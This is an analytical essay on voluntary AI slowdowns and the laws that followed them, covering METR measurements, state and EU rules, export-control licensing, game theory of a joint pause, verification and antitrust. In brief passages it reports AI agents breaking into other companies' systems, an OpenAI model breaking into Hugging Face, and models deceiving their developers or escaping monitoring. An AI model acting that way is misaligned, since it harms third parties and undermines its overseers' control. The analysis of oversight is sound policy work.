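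### Whether anything has slowed

METR published two sets of measurements in November, and neither shows a slowdown. One uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about one hour on older tasks in March 2025.

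METR's other study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, examines the company that has campaigned hardest for pacing. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance with the research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

These figures cannot show that the campaign has failed for good, because the models METR tested came out of work mostly under way before September, and Anthropic announced its largest steps after both studies had appeared. But if time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30% in six weeks and about 9% in 14 days. Even a complete stop for six weeks would have offset only a small part of the past year's growth, and Anthropic stopped only one stage of one model's training.

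The release record looks much the same. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale in September, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which might have come out in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic published the safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and by 17 November the research group Epoch AI was reporting on how Claude Fable 5.2 performed at real work. Two months between models does not look slow to an outsider, but OpenAI says its stricter safety requirements are slowing releases. It may be right, because nobody can know what would otherwise have been released.

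Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what Anthropic's steps would achieve. His two milestones are full automation of AI research and, later, automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
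| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei recommends | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model's figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers are still working. They can keep finding better methods and improving existing models, and the next pretraining run will benefit from what they find.

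All these figures are medians from a wide range of outcomes, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but on these estimates the voluntary steps add about a month at best. The estimates would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for the steps to meet his goal.

### How the pledges compare with binding restraint

The 2026 pledges do rather better on outside checking than those of 2017 or 2023, by the test applied earlier to the biologists' rules.

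| Pledge | What the signatories give up | Who checks | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July petition | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Some secrecy | The evaluators, who would notice if they lost access | Damage to its reputation |
| OpenAI's four agreements | Some secrecy, in chosen areas | The assessors | Damage to its reputation, perhaps a contract dispute |
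| White House Accord | Money and staff time, but no training | Auditors whom the companies hire; the task force follows the dates | Uncertain; the government's displeasure |
| Paris Call | Little | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Disapproval |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks on one model | Evaluators could | Damage to its reputation, perhaps claims from shareholders |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks' use of its best new model in capabilities research | Evaluators could | Very little, since it is an experiment |

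Anthropic's delay comes closest to a binding commitment. The company gave up something of value, and people on its premises could tell if it cheated. It is now a listed company, so investors might sue if it misled them about its training schedule. But such a suit would punish Anthropic for lying, not for starting early. If Amodei announced tomorrow that pretraining had begun early, others could only object publicly.

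It is unclear whether the White House Accord binds companies in practice. The government called it morally binding, but three months earlier it had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, so a company that ignored the accord could not be sure of escaping punishment. However, Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and had shown no wish to punish any of them for going too fast. Even if the government did enforce the accord, it would be enforcing audits, which a company with excellent controls could pass without slowing down.

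### Too little, too private, or too risky

Some critics object to companies setting their own safety rules at all. Leaders of the Future of Life Institute had concluded well before the September essay that such rules must come from outside the companies. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and that days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

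Amodei agrees with much of this. His second essay mostly proposes legislation that would let the government block both the release of a model and its use inside the company. He presents Anthropic's own steps as a demonstration. He disagrees with the critics about what companies should do until such a law exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic can best pull its competitors towards better practices when it is ahead, but that getting ahead also makes them hurry. Amodei admits this. Getting ahead may still be worthwhile if the leader's practices are good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks they are "woefully inadequate".

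Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project support mandatory risk assessments, audits and evaluators, but think that Amodei wants to slow down in the wrong way and for too short a time. Amodei considered two methods: limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research, and blocking the training or deployment of more capable models until safeguards have improved to match. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Lifland prefers limits on computing power. He argues that, given the current science of risk assessment, regulators cannot avoid contested judgements about whether a model is safe enough. Inspectors can check limits on computing power by counting chips. But the same limit would apply to careful and careless companies, so companies would gain nothing from better safeguards.

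The larger disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to make very capable AI safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and expects an extra year or two to make a great difference. Lifland thinks it will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a slowdown that long probably needs an international agreement.

That lead is also the main reason others give for not slowing down. Amodei shares the worry, and he estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. On those figures, a six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. The extra year or two he hoped for in September would use up all of it, unless China also slowed down or the United States lengthened its lead in some other way.

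He wants both tighter controls on chip exports, to hold China back, and talks on safety. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland would take more risk at the start by pausing immediately, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

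Neither plan has been tried. Since September the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. It would let them warn each other after an accident, but it does not commit either of them to delay training its next model.

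## Which voluntary norms have become law?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework, which several of them already did voluntarily. New York will follow in January 2027, and the European Union requires risk assessment and incident reporting for the most capable models. Defenders of voluntary norms often argue that they matter mainly as drafts of later rules, and these laws are the best evidence for that view. NIH used the 1975 Asilomar recommendations in this way.

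NIH made the scientists' draft stricter before enforcing it, whereas California and New York wrote the companies' paperwork requirements into law but left out their most demanding promise, to stop if they could not keep a model's risks within limits. When the US government forced a company to withdraw two models in June 2026, it relied on export law rather than anything researchers had agreed on.

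### What California took from the companies

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, 2025). The legislators built on existing practice. They found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy).

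The closest voluntary equivalent is the set of promises companies made in Seoul in May 2024, which AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Subject | What companies promised at Seoul | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one by the next summit | Write one, publish it and comply with it |
| Danger thresholds | Set out when a model's risks would be intolerable | Describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds |
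| Risks it cannot reduce | Do not develop or deploy the model at all | Describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding on release or extensive internal use |
| Changes to the framework | Explain them publicly | Publish them, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Accidents | "Work toward information sharing" | Report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk |

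Most of these duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that builds equally capable models with less computing could fall outside the law, so a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

SB 53 lets each company decide which risks are too high. A company whose framework allowed it to release a model despite serious risks could comply by following that framework. The law adds a penalty for companies that don't follow their own frameworks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and a smaller share for larger ones. Companies also may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting violations to the attorney general. This protection could matter more than the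 fines, because employees are the most likely to notice a violation.

The first public accusation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Before 2026, such a dispute could have damaged only OpenAI's reputation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because the law asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

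A company can still rewrite its framework, and SB 53 lets it publish the new text up to 30 days after the change. Anthropic's own policy had required publication beforehand. The law may also discourage ambitious promises, because a company can now be fined for breaking them. A cautious lawyer would now prefer "strongly consider pausing" to "pause". Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause, but it gave other reasons, and nobody has shown that the law influenced it.

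California legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns, according to a State Assembly analysis. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

### How New York replaced its ban

New York came closer to turning the promise to stop into law. In June 2025, legislators passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, which would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation, so the company alone would not have decided whether its model was safe enough.

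Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The word "unreasonable" does lack specificity, although courts routinely apply similar standards in negligence cases. Hochul may also have felt pressure from Washington. On 11 December, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes.

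The replacement, which Hochul signed in March 2026, has no ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the new version also cut the fines to a tenth of the original amount and adopted California's revenue threshold. The final text from the New York State Senate repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. The law is stricter than SB 53 in a few respects. Companies must report a critical incident within 72 hours and pay for a new state office that can write further rules. They also may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement with that office. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing.

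Both states also define a reportable incident narrowly. New York's original bill would have required companies to report some near misses, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own in a way that showed an increased risk. Under the final versions, most incidents count only if someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic, except in some cases where a model deceives its developers. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 would probably have met the original definition, but it might not meet either final one.

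State law has since become somewhat stricter again. Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits from January 2028, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, according to the law blog Terms.Law (2026). California had dropped the same requirement less than a year earlier.

### What Europe added

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes additional duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In 2023, companies had voluntarily promised the White House to do much of this testing and protection. They had also promised to share information about risks, but not to report accidents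 to a regulator by a deadline.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any company had a safety framework, so the original proposal can't have been based on one. The frameworks more visibly influenced the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter must write a framework with risk thresholds, and may go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code therefore keeps the Seoul promise to stop. The company still makes the judgement, but it has to explain its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. Meta refused to sign the code but must still obey the Act.

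The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month.

| Law | Who enforces it | Largest fine | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Attorney general | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | Yes, a court could have |
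| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not because a model is dangerous |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |

The EU's two limits on fines are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. A company with ten times that turnover could be fined €150 million, a significant sum even for a rich company. Losing the European market would cost more. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission can control models that a company trains in California and uses only internally.

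### Licensing by export control

The US federal government began with a voluntary scheme, set out in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order required the National Security Agency to decide, using classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

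An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due, after David Sacks and other technology leaders called to object. Some feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing. The final version seemed mild, and *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interpreted this as a sign that opponents of regulation were still in charge. Critics at Just Security complained that a voluntary scheme cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound".

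Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign users, which made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. By the test applied earlier to the biologists' rules, this was the most binding restraint yet placed on an AI model, because Anthropic lost sales of a finished product for 19 days and breaking export law can bring heavy penalties. It could still train new models throughout.

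OpenAI then agreed to the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026).

Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October analysis for Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner makes the argument at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounted to a licence, but together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August and refused to publish it. The Center leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

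They are right about the effect, at least for those two companies that summer. But the procedure differed from ordinary licensing, in which applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Under the 1976 NIH guidelines, biologists could look up which containment level an experiment needed.

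The Commerce Department imposed this restraint using a power meant for controlling exports. Researchers had not agreed on a norm for officials to adopt. Self-governance did play one part. Anthropic had voluntarily published evidence of how well Mythos Preview could hack, and Conner traces the executive order to that announcement. After seeing what followed, companies may be less frank about the next dangerous model.

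### Whether self-governance led to law or delayed it

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes the case for starting with voluntary rules. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could have created a lot of pointless work and missed the worst dangers. He bases this on Anthropic's experience with its own policy, where requirements that matter little can take up 95% of the effort. A company can correct such a mistake much faster than a legislature can. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, hoping legislators would learn from companies' disclosures what to regulate.

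By June he thought transparency was no longer enough, and wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". He proposed compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Strict testing would be easier for Anthropic than for a newcomer, but that does not make the proposal wrong.

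Voluntary promises may instead delay laws by making them look unnecessary, as Hagendorff warned in 2019. The timing is consistent with this, since NIH issued its guidelines 16 months after Asilomar, while SB 53 took effect more than two years after Anthropic published the first company framework. But industry opposition could explain the delay just as well, and California's legislators cited the gaps in voluntary reporting as a reason to act. The White House Accord may be better evidence for Hagendorff's view, since Trump praised the companies for policing themselves while his administration was challenging state laws.

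The frameworks probably did more to weaken the laws than to delay them. Because companies were already publishing frameworks, the leading ones could easily accept a law requiring them, and legislators settled for that requirement when audits, larger fines and New York's ban met resistance. Without the frameworks, the result might have been stricter laws or, as the veto of SB 1047 suggests, no laws at all.

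In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The bill has a similar aim to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement but is more specific, because it would also ban systems with listed "precursor" traits. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that this ban would make some of today's AI illegal. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said the next Congress should make a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority.

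## What stops companies that want to slow down from doing so together?

The laws passed so far mostly let each company decide whether to stop training. By the summer of 2026, some companies said they would like to slow down if others did too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* refers to a problem in game theory in which everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each does better by refusing.

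If Axios is right, companies need someone to punish cheating, but if a company that races alone also endangers itself, they may only need to trust one another.

### Two companies and a pause

Suppose two equally advanced companies must each decide whether to pause or continue, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| One company's payoff | If its rival pauses | If its rival continues |
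|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 3 | 0 |
| It continues | 5 | 1 |

If its rival pauses, a company gets a payoff of 5 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If its rival continues, it gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Each company does better by continuing whatever its rival does, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Trust does not help, because a company that is certain its rival will pause still gains 2 by continuing.

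A penalty for continuing can change this. Suppose a company that continues loses S with probability p, an average loss of pS. Continuing while the rival pauses is then worth 5 − pS, and pausing with it is still worth 3, so a mutual pause holds when pS is at least 2. A reputational loss of 0.5 is too small even if it is certain, because continuing is still worth 4.5. A penalty of 3 is enough if inspectors catch at least two in three breaches.

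When penalties are slightly too weak, with pS between 1 and 2, a company would rather pause than race alongside its rival, but would still rather race alone than join a pause. One company then pauses while the other races, and the one that pauses gets 0, less than it would have got with no penalty.

Repetition can sometimes replace the penalty. Suppose the companies face the same choice many times, and each will abandon the pause permanently if the other breaks it. A company that breaks the pause first gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. With these numbers, a company does at least as well by keeping the pause as long as the chance of another round is at least one half.

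### When racing alone is dangerous

Now suppose that a company racing alone would probably cause an accident that hurt it too, so that its payoff falls from 5 to 2. The company then does better by pausing if its rival pauses (3 instead of 2) and by continuing if its rival continues (1 instead of 0). Each company wants to do whatever the other does, so trust alone can sustain the pause. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 3q and continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so pausing is better when q is above one half.

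Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, used the same comparison in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) to identify five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. One is trust, and the other four change how much trust a company needs.

| Condition | Change to the example | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | More than 1/2 |
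| Cooperating brings larger shared gains | Both pausing pays 4, not 3 | More than 1/3 |
| Pausing alone costs less | The lone pauser gets 0.5, not 0 | More than 1/3 |
| Racing alone gains less | The lone racer gets 1, not 2 | More than 1/3 |
| Racing together is worse | Both continuing pays 0.5, not 1 | More than 1/3 |

OpenAI had already tried to meet some of these conditions by promising in its charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. Outside pressure can also help. American nuclear operators inspect one another through their own institute, which most observers consider more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear programme and can impose real sanctions.

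They also warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single-round game, because a company that fell behind might have no chance to retaliate. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, cooperation could become harder while accidents become more dangerous.

### How rivals and information can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build AI. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and has a random skill level c between 0 and a maximum μ. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

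A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1, meaning the largest possible advantage in skill matters as much as dropping every precaution.

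| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" models AI development as a race between teams and finds that adding teams makes a disaster more likely in every case it compares. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it risks less by cutting precautions. Knowing how skilled the teams are also adds danger, because a team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by being careless. When every team's skill is public, the leader can stay ahead only if it limits its safety level to its lead over the runner-up divided by e, which measures how much each team minds another team winning.

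There are exceptions. Extra teams reduce the danger if skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own skill, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances. At low enmity, it can also be safer for teams to know everybody's skill than only their own, as the bottom two rows show.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single finish line and a winner whose AI decides everything. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race with only a modest prize for being first. The model also leaves out agreements. Even so, it gives companies a reason to be careful about what they disclose, because revealing how capable their models are might make the race worse. A pause requires companies to show one another that they have stopped, but they can do that without revealing their models' capabilities.

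### Which version fits the companies

Some evidence supports the version in which trust is enough. A company with the payoffs in the first table would never pause alone, yet OpenAI stopped its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 and Anthropic postponed pretraining in November, without waiting for competitors. OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, which Axios reports was the first security breach that Sam Altman had felt "viscerally". An accident that hurts the company that races reduces its payoff from 5 to 2.

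But both companies gave up only weeks or months, and a longer pause presumably makes racing alone more rewarding and so more tempting. Companies may also disagree about the danger. Mark Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown in September, and one capable company that expects to gain more by racing can break a pause that all the others would have kept. Some companies may not want a joint pause at all. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market depends on enthusiasm for AI, so a pause could be expensive even if nobody cheated.

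On balance, the evidence suggests that trust would be enough for short delays by Anthropic and OpenAI, but that a long pause across the industry would need a penalty. Planning for a penalty is also safer, because a pause with inspectors and a large enough penalty would hold whether or not trust alone was enough.

### Measuring a slowdown

An agreement to slow down can't be enforced unless others can tell when a company has broken it. Legislators have mostly relied on the number of computing operations used to train a model, with thresholds of 10²⁶ in California and 10²⁵ in the EU. In December 2026, a paper by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave them reason to doubt this measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than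 10²⁶ operations to train. It also reports that outsiders had usually overestimated the number of operations, and that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than extra computing.

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Anthropic has supported a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The lower threshold would cover more models for now, but legislators would soon have to lower it again.

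In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using a different measure, pretraining loss, which scores how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training. Companies would agree on loss limits and not cross one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike a count of operations, pretraining loss reflects improvements in algorithms. It can also show changes in the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

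The drawback is that companies can make a model much more capable after pretraining. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with almost identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. A company at the limit could therefore put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment risks of its own.

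Companies could also manipulate the perplexity score. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might not be able to tell whether a new training objective or an unusual dataset was an honest choice. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would still welcome a perplexity limit as a first standard that companies could improve.

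Anthropic prefers to combine measures of what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work on new models is done by AI. A combination is harder to manipulate than a single score, but it leaves more room to argue about whether a company has broken the agreement. Every such argument lowers p, the chance that a breach leads to a penalty.

### What outsiders would have to see

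The evidence an inspector needs depends on what the companies have agreed to limit.

| Limit | What an outsider would have to see | How a company might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in one training run | Which chips ran, and for how long | Use better algorithms |
| Pretraining loss | Results on a shared test, plus the training code and data | Lower the score on purpose, or train more afterwards |
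| Share of computing spent on capabilities | A record of every job in the company | Rent chips elsewhere, or relabel the work |
| Wait before using a new model for research | The date training ended and logs of internal use | Claim that the model is not new enough to count |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the third option in the most detail. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, and with what code and data. It would sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not, convert its use of different chips into a common unit, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects it had classified as harmless. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

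This differs from a limit on single training runs, and Kaplan's figures undermine it less. Kaplan still considers computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In a post introducing the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway improvement by AI that builds better AI) by a year. Companies could use the freed chips to serve customers, whose share of computing rises from 19% to 51% in Larsen and Dean's illustration. Pausing this way would therefore cost a company less than switching the chips off.

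Dean and Larsen admit a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic procedure. They believe extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company with a 15% cap could use 21%, or 40% more than it agreed to.

Deciding which jobs count as capabilities work also takes judgement, because work that makes models safer can make them more capable too. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend counting doubtful cases as capabilities work. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but that would leave the company no room for extra safety research.

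Kaplan's figures create a different problem for enforcing a slowdown by monitoring the largest data centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong comment, argues that if frontier models need so little computing, smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's claim covered only "most" of the Claude models it released that year, so its strongest may have used more.

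Companies will not want inspectors to pass their methods to competitors. METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests a way around this. Anthropic made redactions, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. An auditor could likewise confirm that a company had stopped without revealing how its models work. Competitors would have to trust the auditor and would probably want a say in choosing it.

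### Whether an agreed pause would be legal

Even with good measures and trusted inspectors, a company's lawyers might advise against signing an agreement to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but condemn a few types without hearing any justification. Those types include agreements to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

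Even if a court weighs the benefits, it may not accept safety as a defence. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead concedes that judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would harm people who never bought the product.

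The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a company whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on that model, and other developers would pause similar models until the problem was under control. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, but high risk if companies sign a formal one. The risk is somewhere in between if each company has a separate contract with the same auditor.

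The features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are therefore also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove collusion. In the version of the example where trust is enough, if pausing together carried an expected legal cost of more than 1, its payoff would fall from 3 to less than 2, and the companies would go back to racing.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei's first pacing essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. The leaders had not settled how much to slow down or when, so it is hard to see what they had agreed to. But even a weak case is expensive to defend, and a company that loses an American antitrust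 case can owe three times the damage it caused.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one, and he was right about much of that work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways companies can cooperate, including joint testing, incident reporting and shared computing for safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic had already run trial tests of each other's models in 2025. But Amodei had good reason to ask for a waiver, because a joint pause is the form of cooperation most likely to cause legal trouble.

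A waiver might not be enough, because state attorneys general and private claimants, such as the subscribers, can sue even when federal officials choose not to. New federal guidance could explain when courts should weigh a pause's benefits. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at defined danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He thought this the least likely remedy in the near term. He does not want a general exemption for AI companies, and neither did most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November, although they welcomed guidance. They have a point, because companies allowed to stop competing for the sake of safety could also use the permission to protect their profits.

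Antitrust law may explain why companies that want to pause together have gone no further than speeches and essays, although it cannot explain why a company does not pause on its own. Nobody will know how much the law matters until the legal risk is gone.

### How far the lead over China stretches

Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and he puts that lead at 6 to 12 months at most in normal circumstances. This closely matches what Armstrong and colleagues derived for a race in which everyone's skill is public. In their model, at an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.25 supports a safety level of only 0.25. The leader can reach 0.5 by doubling the lead or halving the enmity.

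Amodei's proposed export controls would lengthen the lead and his proposed talks would reduce the enmity, but the controls could also increase the enmity. If they doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would have no more room for caution than before.

American AI companies' closest competitors are one another. China's progress limits how long a slowdown can last, but it does not explain why these companies have not agreed on a short one, which would use up only part of their lead over China.

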